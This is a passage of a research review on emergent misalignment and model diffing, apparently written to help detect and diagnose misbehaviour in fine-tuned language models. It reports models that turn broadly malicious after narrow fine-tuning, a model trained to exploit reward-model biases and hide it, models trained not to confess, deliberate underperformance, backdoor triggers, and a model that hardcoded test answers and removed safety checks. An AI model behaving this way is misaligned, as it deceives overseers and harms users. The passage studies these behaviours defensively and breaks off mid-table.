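Flattery and a reluctance to refuse are related habits, but in emergent misalignment the new behaviour has no obvious connection with the training data. Betley and co-workers discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued for enslaving humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the control that makes this effect useful for paired comparisons. When Betley and co-workers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

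In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI built more pairs of this kind. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on correct answers stayed aligned, and models fine-tuned on wrong ones became broadly misaligned. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. When the datasets mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure.

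### Ranking latents by how much they change

To find out what the misaligned models had in common, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. The search had four steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and record the average strength of each latent.
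2. Rank the latents by how much they rose, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate these ten most strongly.

The most effective latent, tenth in the ranking, is active on the speech of morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training through role-play. The researchers call it the toxic persona latent. The increase in its activation distinguished every misaligned fine-tuned model they examined from every aligned one. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, such as joke advice to do something reckless.

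The ranking is an ancestor comparison, so it also picks up changes that any fine-tuning on the same subject would cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared siblings instead:

change in latent i = average strength after training on bad advice − average strength after training on good advice

They did this for four open models and three subjects. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no evident connection with alignment. The researchers read descriptions of these latents to choose about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when turned up. Latents drawn at random from the same 200 almost never did, so reading the descriptions helped. But the size of a latent's change did not predict how well it steered the model, so a large change is a reason to test a latent and only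 weak evidence that it matters.

Steering can also cause misalignment through a different mechanism from fine-tuning. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning the same model on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that were most effective at causing misalignment did not consistently restore alignment in the fine-tuned models, so those models' misalignment probably depended on something else.

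Wang and colleagues also repaired the model that had learned insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after the same amount of training on correct health advice. The quick repair suggests that the model still had most of what it needed to behave well. But the version repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the version repaired with secure code, so the health advice seems to have stopped the misalignment from spreading without undoing what the model had learned from insecure code.

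### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

Soligo, Turner and co-workers looked for a common mechanism without using an autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers. Adding the resulting misalignment direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, while removing the direction made many different misaligned models better aligned, including ones it had not come from. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

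Turner and co-workers had built these models as model organisms by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Other researchers now widely use the models or their datasets, and the tests of Delta-Crosscoder included models of this kind. Nadaf independently checked the three published models and found that fine-tuning had moved their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same form.

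The agreement may not extend far beyond bad advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. They also converted advice datasets into code and code datasets into advice while keeping the content, and either conversion cut misalignment by about half on average. A direction shared by three advice datasets could therefore partly reflect their common format.

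### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only about medicine, or to be harmful in general. Both fit the training data, since every example is about medicine and nothing penalises the model for changing elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares the two. To keep a model narrowly misaligned, the paper uses KL regularisation, which penalises the model for moving away from the original model's predictions.

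*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a three-part explanation of why fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution, in which the model is harmful across many topics, over the narrow one, in which it is harmful only on the fine-tuning topic. First, the general solution reaches a lower loss for the same amount of change in the weights, so training favours it. Second, it is more stable. Small disturbances to the weights do less damage, so later steps are less likely to move the model away from it. Third, it has more influence on text like that used in pretraining, which suggests that the model already uses the general concept to predict what people write. Fine-tuning then only has to strengthen an existing distinction between harmful and harmless speakers, whereas the narrow solution also needs a rule for when to behave harmfully.

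If narrow solutions were easy to reach, some ordinary training runs should find one by chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the training data better than another but stayed better aligned on other subjects. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest alignment advantage for a better-fitting run was about two points out of 100. In general, models became more misaligned as their loss on the bad advice fell.

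This supports the explanation only weakly. The runs used the same model and data, and many had similar loss curves, so they may have explored few alternatives. The experiment also shows that small tests can mislead, because on just 24 of the same 320 questions, the largest advantage was about 15 points, which could easily have been mistaken for a narrow solution.

Nadaf tested whether the general solution depends on something present before fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a few directions for the speaker's character. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character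 directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

But the model with the directions removed also failed to learn the bad advice, so removing them did not make it narrowly misaligned. It may have needed the general concept of a reckless speaker to learn even the narrow lesson. However, the same judge scored both outcomes for alignment, so anything that made all the answers look better would have lowered both misalignment scores. In a related experiment, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that deleting a small set of weights identified from one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on another.

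Even general misalignment affects some questions much more than others, and the starting model's activations partly predict which. Zhang and colleagues used models' activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how each question would score afterwards, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation. Li and colleagues measured how far each question was from the training questions in the original model's activations. Closer questions got more malicious answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of questions, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would be for individual questions.

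### Erosion or a new character

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that training on insecure code erodes the alignment added by earlier training, so the model moves back towards its base, which had learned harmful text along with everything else. If this is right, the misaligned model has lost some of the alignment that its aligned counterpart kept. According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning has instead strengthened a character that the model learned from the pretraining data. Both accounts trace the harmful material to pretraining.

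Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its instruction-tuned version, and the latter after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test used a reply in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and misaligned models gave this reply similar probabilities, much higher than the instruction-tuned model did. Giordani then computed an alignment direction for each layer from activations on insecure code:

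alignment direction = average activation of instruction-tuned model − average activation of base model

Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-tuned model in early layers and moved towards the base model in later ones. Giordani regards this as the strongest evidence for erosion. But the measurement detects movement only along the line between those two models, so it would give the same result for a misaligned model that had moved slightly back towards the base and much further in some new direction. The activations also came from the kind of text used in fine-tuning, where one would expect changes anyway.

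Giordani also compared the gradients, the changes to the weights that each example would produce, for the same code paired with an ordinary request and with an educational one. Gradients from the two datasets were often unrelated or opposed. However, Giordani first subtracted the average gradient, which removes what the datasets have in common and can make a small difference look like opposition. Nadaf found that the first training step in another model had nearly the same effect for both datasets. The difference was about 7% of the shared effect, although it was in the direction of more misalignment for the ordinary requests.

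Models with less alignment to lose provide a better test. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Before fine-tuning, it had given bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly misaligned. Losing refusal training therefore can't explain the effect. But the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning could have eroded that.

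OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined whether fine-tuning weakens something protective by looking at the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, so fine-tuning had weakened something protective. But many of the latents that restored alignment best had little effect when the researchers turned them down in the original GPT-4o. The toxic persona latent, by contrast, caused misalignment when turned up in the original model and reduced it when turned down in the misaligned models.

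This asymmetry is the best evidence that erosion of the assistant's character isn't the whole explanation. If it were, removing that character should have made the original model malicious. But the latents were turned down one at a time, so the others may have preserved that character. Turning down the whole group together would be a stronger test.

Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they ultimately came from. If fine-tuning had simply returned a model to its base, the two should score similarly on individual questions, whichever bad dataset the developer had used. But their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, typical scores usually differed, and the pattern depended on the dataset. Some of the mismatch may be due to the different prompt format used for the base models, which follow instructions poorly. *Character as a Latent Variable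 in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against general damage as the explanation, because fine-tuned models kept their other abilities. This evidence does not rule out a selective loss of safety training.

Some erosion probably does occur. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data. The model gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent responses after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and in 4.5% after training on scatological material. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggests how both accounts could be partly right. It studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Narrow training of any kind brought their representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful data made the models prefer the harmful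 answers. If language models work similarly, any narrow training could weaken their defences, and the content of the data would determine how their behaviour changes.

### Shared attention heads

Fine-tuned models that move in the same direction could still use different parts to do so. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads common to three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the medical, financial and sports datasets. Heads in the same position should correspond because all three versions came from one starting model.

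For each fine-tuned model, the researchers copied one head's output at a time into the starting model and measured how far this turned a later layer's activation towards the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads by this effect. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would be extremely unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the starting model, and did the same with random heads from the same layers:

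| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter for the financial and sports models. In the medical model, replacing random heads produced about a third of the reduction. All the figures come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

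In the last test, Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads between the misaligned models and measured how much more probable a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one under each model. Outputs from another model's heads restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least on fixed answers.

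This doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the same weights, because the heads could be passing on changes made in different earlier layers. The datasets also all consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions agree across advice datasets. A model trained on insecure code would be a stronger test of whether emergent misalignment has a common circuit.

### Equal scores, different behaviours

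These comparisons rely on a score to decide which models count as misaligned. In the usual method, from Betley and co-workers, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores on the boundary, and got misalignment rates ranging from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate also depends on the questions. Betley and co-workers reported 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

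A reliable overall rate could still hide what changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It removes test questions that overlap with the subject of the fine-tuning data, and it compares nearly every bad dataset with a harmless one that uses the same prompts. For each behaviour, it measures how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning used up:

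shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the share of answers showing a behaviour rises by 20 percentage points, the shift is 0.5 when the share starts at 60% and 0.2 when it starts at zero.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared the resulting 104 models. The misalignment rate on the usual eight questions tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. In 68% of the pairs with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A dataset of bad mathematics also had a rate of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. The deception figure looks larger than it is, because between 46% and 70% of the original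 models' answers already counted as deceptive. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some differences could come from the random seed.

A poor score undermines every stage of an internal comparison. The score determines which answers are averaged to compute a misalignment direction. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to recommend something harmful. Directions computed from such different answers could differ even if the models shared a mechanism, which might explain part of the mismatch that Li and colleagues found between code and medical advice. Researchers usually judge steering by the same kind of score, so a latent that produces one kind of bad answer can seem to control misalignment as a whole. For example, the toxic persona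 latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it factually wrong more often.

The score can also make two models look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned. The educational version, supposedly the harmless control, gave between 4.5% and 8.0%. Someone who assumed the original result carried over to this model would have looked inside it for the cause of a difference that didn't exist.

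A model may also seem to resist misalignment only because fine-tuning modified little of it. In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any behaviour after fine-tuning on any of the 13 datasets. The fine-tuning used LoRA, and only 16 of that model's 64 layers have the attention parts that LoRA was set to modify. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may therefore have had less effect on this model. If so, comparing it with the models that did change would reveal more about the fine-tuning method than about resistance to misalignment.

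Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem in a GPT-4o model they had trained to cheat on programming tests. It scored zero for misalignment on their main evaluation, but on other tests it was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that blocked it. The toxic persona latent was also more active, though less so than in the broadly misaligned models. A researcher who relied on the main score would have used this model as an aligned control, and the latent's raised activation would have made the difference between aligned and misaligned models look smaller than it was.

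## Planted behaviours: how often a comparison finds what was trained in

Researchers still disagree about what fine-tuning changes in a misaligned model, so they have no agreed answer to check a diagnosis against. A model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, provides one. The researcher gives the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. The share of correct answers over many such trials shows how well the investigator's method works.

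In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, Marks and co-workers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. Human teams then looked for the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it, and contrasts this with another game in which prompting models and reading their answers was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

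Four teams are a small sample, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Later tests mostly use language models as investigators, because each run starts with no knowledge of earlier runs.

### Traces on unrelated text

One of the most encouraging results comes from a very simple comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The method works like this:

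1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the passages.
3. Turn each average difference into words. A tool called the logit lens treats the difference as if it were a final activation and lists the next tokens it would favour. Another tool, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that pairs words with themselves, so that the model tends to write a word for whatever the difference represents.
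4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.
5. Give the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which has to describe what the fine-tuning was about.

For a model with planted false beliefs about baking cakes, the words from the comparison included "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with the start of a cake recipe. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

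The researchers tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents that presented them as true. Six had become misaligned through training on bad advice, six gave hints about a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. When the agent had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

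The pass mark was low because the agent only had to name the subject of the false facts. It scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the differences. The comparison therefore reveals what a model has learned much better than plain prompting does, but it usually reveals the subject and not the details.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to describe activation differences in whole sentences. The network was trained to describe single activations well enough that a second network could rebuild them from the descriptions. When it was given activation differences instead, its descriptions contained the secret word for most of the secret-word models. On models misaligned by bad advice, it did better than prompting but worse than the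 best existing comparisons.

### Why the traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned models but replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the constant signal had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of three models, so the signal had been making their predictions worse.

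This explanation suggests mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data as a remedy. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. The planted beliefs also weakened, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

Minder and colleagues therefore warn that success on such models may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. When they examined ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace of it. They recommend that anyone building a model organism mix as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the behaviour.

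### Fifty-six models and no reference

*AuditBench* reports weaker results for methods that examine a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, training two on example conversations and two on synthetic documents describing the behaviour. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess. One learned to imitate evasive answers, while the other did the same and also learned from confessions marked as bad.

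The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. This tool did not examine the target's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers. On models whose training also penalised confessions, these tools lowered the average by three or four percentage points. Across all tools, average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

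Some tools found the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tests by writing the answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone diagnosing a training failure could likewise have a list of relevant latents and still not identify the cause.

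None of these tools compares the target with the original Llama, so the low scores are not evidence against comparing models. They do suggest how hard the task is for an investigator who has no reference model. The scores also don't show why some targets were so much harder. The training method may have hidden the behaviour better, or the model may have shown it less often.

### The same quirk, trained seven ways

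In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by varying the training method while holding the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They used three harmless quirks: a preference for Italian dishes, a habit of mentioning submarines in answers about military matters, and a set of eight false beliefs about cakes, such as that they should be baked at 450°F or need a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

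The researchers trained each quirk into OLMo2-1B in seven ways. The most realistic was to change or add less than 2.5% of the preference pairs in the model's ordinary DPO training and rerun the whole stage. The other six methods trained the finished model further on new preference pairs, example answers or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. They repeated all this with Gemma 3 1B. Including some extra runs that varied the order or source of the data, they had 61 models.

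The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the different versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on 435 relevant prompts. The rate was around 30% for the cake beliefs, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Most versions came within six percentage points of the version built into ordinary training. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in at most 1% of answers. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main results because an investigator could too often guess the quirk in some of them from ordinary answers.

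They then applied four interpretability methods to the difference between each model and an ancestor. The first two were steering and the logit lens, used much as Minder and colleagues had used them. The third, the Jacobian lens, resembles the logit lens but corrects for the later layers' average effect on the activation. The fourth was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. A second language model, which was not given a description of the quirk, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.

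### Equal quirks, unequal scores

The scores varied enormously between versions of the same quirk. The table shows five OLMo models that mention submarines about equally often. The last two columns give the share of the logit lens's probability that fell on words related to the quirk, in the model's last layer and in the layer before it:

| Training method | Quirk rate | Last layer | Layer before |
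|---|---|---|---|
| Built into ordinary DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Example answers, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Example answers, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

In the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest, but the model with the highest score has the lowest score one layer earlier. An investigator who looked at a single layer could therefore rank these models in almost any order. Szablewski and colleagues use each model's best layer for their main results. This avoids some of the problem but gives the methods an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, because a real investigator wouldn't know which layer to trust.

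No training method consistently made the quirks easiest to find. The rankings changed with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability method. Generating new submarine data with a different procedure also changed the rankings, and made the quirk harder to find with the logit lens and steering. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this on the cake beliefs, which the interpretability methods rarely found in any case.

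The results came closest to a general rule for the realistic models, in which the researchers had built the quirk into ordinary DPO training. Activation oracles and steering gave these models the lowest or second-lowest scores for practically every quirk and base model. The logit lens gave one exception, for Italian food in OLMo, but that model's highest score came from the middle layer, where the researchers judged the Italian-food scores no better than noise.

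Sparse autoencoders, which had helped teams in the auditing game, did even worse, with only one of 12 models scoring above the noise level on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues caution that they tried only one ready-made dictionary at one layer, so a dictionary trained for the purpose might do better.

### Learning a quirk from another model

The researchers trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Teacher and student always had different base models. This matters because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits even from answers unrelated to those traits. Students had to show the quirk about as often as the models they were matched to.

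Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the trained models but only 16.3% of the time for their students. The teacher's own training made a large difference:

| Teacher's training | Success on its students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Example answers | 28.9% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. A student trained on a teacher's normal answers never sees that data. This explanation is plausible, but distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Oracles did particularly well on another set of students, whose teachers were ordinary models given only an instruction to show the quirk. Some of these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers, so the two sets of students aren't directly comparable.

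Two models that show a quirk equally often can also differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that some had lost much of their ability to chat. Two cake models showed the false beliefs equally often, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61).

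Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the spread that looks like an effect of the training method. Researchers can't simply correct for it, though. In medical models with planted biases, Wang and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more chat quality. All of this evidence is correlational.

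The main limits of the *Lottery* experiments are that the models are small and the quirks are harmless. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a preference for submarines may be stored quite differently from a hidden objective. The experiments still show that one model organism is a poor test of a method, because the method can score very differently on another model with an equally strong version of the same quirk.

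### The disagreement about mixing

Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated data, the proportion at which the agents in the earlier study had failed. The mixing did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, activation oracles did clearly worse with mixed data in two, clearly better in two, and about the same in four.

Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and added ordinary text, so the planted beliefs could weaken as more text was added. Szablewski and colleagues instead kept the quirk equally strong, which sometimes took more quirk data. For the cake beliefs in OLMo, the mixed DPO version was trained on about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed version on 2,688. Weaker beliefs may therefore explain part of the effect that Minder and colleagues found, but they can't explain all of it, because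 the beliefs weakened only a little in two of the three models. Minder and colleagues also tested mixing only on models trained on synthetic documents, and they used different tools to read those models.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. Their medical models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little to fix. Mixing also made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the added data's formatting.

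### Which model to compare with

A reference model helps a great deal. In the submarine models, the logit lens put up to 68.7% of its probability on relevant words when applied to the difference between two models, but at most about 0.001% when applied to the same layer of a fine-tuned model alone.

The choice of reference model also matters, although the evidence is mixed. Minder and colleagues normally compared each fine-tuned chat model with the chat model it started from. For five false facts in two models, they also used the earlier base model, so the difference included all of the chat training. The traces became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Narrow fine-tuning apparently leaves a signal strong enough for the comparison to work even with an earlier reference model.

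In an appendix, Szablewski and colleagues compared two kinds of reference model, ancestors and siblings. The ancestor was the checkpoint from before DPO. The sibling had gone through the same DPO training without the quirk, with the data in a different order. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, while the logit lens gave widely different ones. The sibling was not a clear improvement, although it should have made the quirk easier to see. The reason may be that its reshuffled training introduced random differences of its own.

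A sibling is more obviously useful for catching false detections. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. For each backdoored model, they trained a sibling as a control, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One method examined which tokens the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to. In some backdoored models it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore showed that a model had learned to respond to the trigger, but not necessarily that it had a backdoor, and a comparison with the ancestor alone would not have revealed this.

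### When comparing outputs is enough

Comparing two models' internals takes access and effort, and may not be necessary. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that use only the models' written answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences so that each group can become a general claim. In the second, a separate reader model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder in that reader is used to find latents that are more active on one model's answers than on the other's.

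The result shows that asking a language model for the differences works about as well as a more elaborate analysis of the same text. The autoencoder is never given the internals of the two models under comparison, so the result doesn't show that reading outputs is as good as examining internals, though the title is easy to misread that way.

Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the simpler method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that silently assumed its user was a woman. They instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers to their prompts and found that none stated the assumption. They did not try an internal comparison, which might have revealed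 it.

An investigator can also compare the probabilities that the models give to possible words in their answers. These can reveal traces of training that the text lacks, because they cover words that a model nearly wrote. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a method that lists the tokens whose probability fine-tuning raised most often on ordinary text. On backdoors that nobody had tried to hide, it did as well as any comparison of weights or activations. But the test was easier than a real investigation, because it scored each method by how high the method ranked a target word that a real investigator wouldn't know. All the models also came from the same four-billion-parameter model.

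The 68.7% in the table of submarine models supports the same conclusion. That score comes from the last layer, where using the logit lens is nearly the same as comparing the two models' predictions. One layer earlier, the lens showed almost nothing. When fine-tuning has added a behaviour, it therefore makes sense to compare the models' answers first and then their probabilities.

Examining a model's internals should help most with behaviours that the available prompts don't bring out. It may also help when someone has tried to hide a behaviour, although Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single comparison that worked against every attempt.

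Minder and colleagues found that activation differences easily beat prompting, while in *AuditBench* the best prompting tools beat everything that used internals. But Minder's agent had a reference model, and the *AuditBench* agent did not. The *AuditBench* agent also had help writing varied prompts, while the prompting agent in Minder's study had to think of its own questions. A fair test would give one agent the best prompting tools and another the same tools plus activation differences, and run both on the same models.

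### From an added behaviour to a missing mechanism

In all these tests, the investigator succeeds by naming the behaviour. Someone diagnosing a failed training run already knows which behaviour is missing and wants to know why. An agent can get full marks for describing eight false beliefs about cakes without identifying any attention head that helps produce them.

Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on the first words of an unrelated web page. But a mechanism such as the running value in multiplication isn't needed there, so averaging activations over ordinary text would probably not reveal it. To find it, researchers need inputs that require the mechanism, so they need some idea of what it does.

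Sibling comparisons are more relevant to diagnosing training failures than comparisons with an ancestor, but researchers have tested them least. A failed model has usually had as much training as the successful one and may have learned something else instead, whereas the ancestor was never trained to produce the planted behaviour. The subtraction works in either direction, so the ancestor can still be treated as the failed model, and the difference will include whatever it lacks.

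The method used to score these comparisons applies to training failures better than the scores themselves do. Researchers could cause the same failure in several ways, choose failed models that behave alike on more than one measure, and ask an investigator who doesn't know the cause to find it. Howe's networks that could not learn to copy from earlier text would be a good start, because Howe caused that failure in two known ways.

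## When a difference between two models explains the failure

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what caused it, but the cause of an ordinary training failure isn't known in advance. Someone who finds a difference between a successful model and a failed one has to argue that it caused the failure, because even a large, repeatable difference may not be the cause.

### Differences that arise by chance

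Suppose a researcher does ten training runs, five of which succeed, and checks each for a yes-or-no feature, such as having a certain kind of attention head. If the feature is unrelated to success and each run has a 50% chance of having it, the ten answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely patterns. In two of these patterns, the feature separates the runs perfectly, appearing either in all the successful runs and none of the failed ones, or in all the failed runs and none of the successful ones. The probability that an unrelated feature separates the runs perfectly is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.2%.

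That would be reassuring if the researcher had checked only one feature, but a dictionary of latents offers thousands:

expected false leads = number of features × 2 / 2^(number of runs)

| Runs, half of them successful | Chance for one unrelated feature | False leads among 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2/1,024 | about 20 |
| 20 | 2/1,048,576 | about 0.02 |

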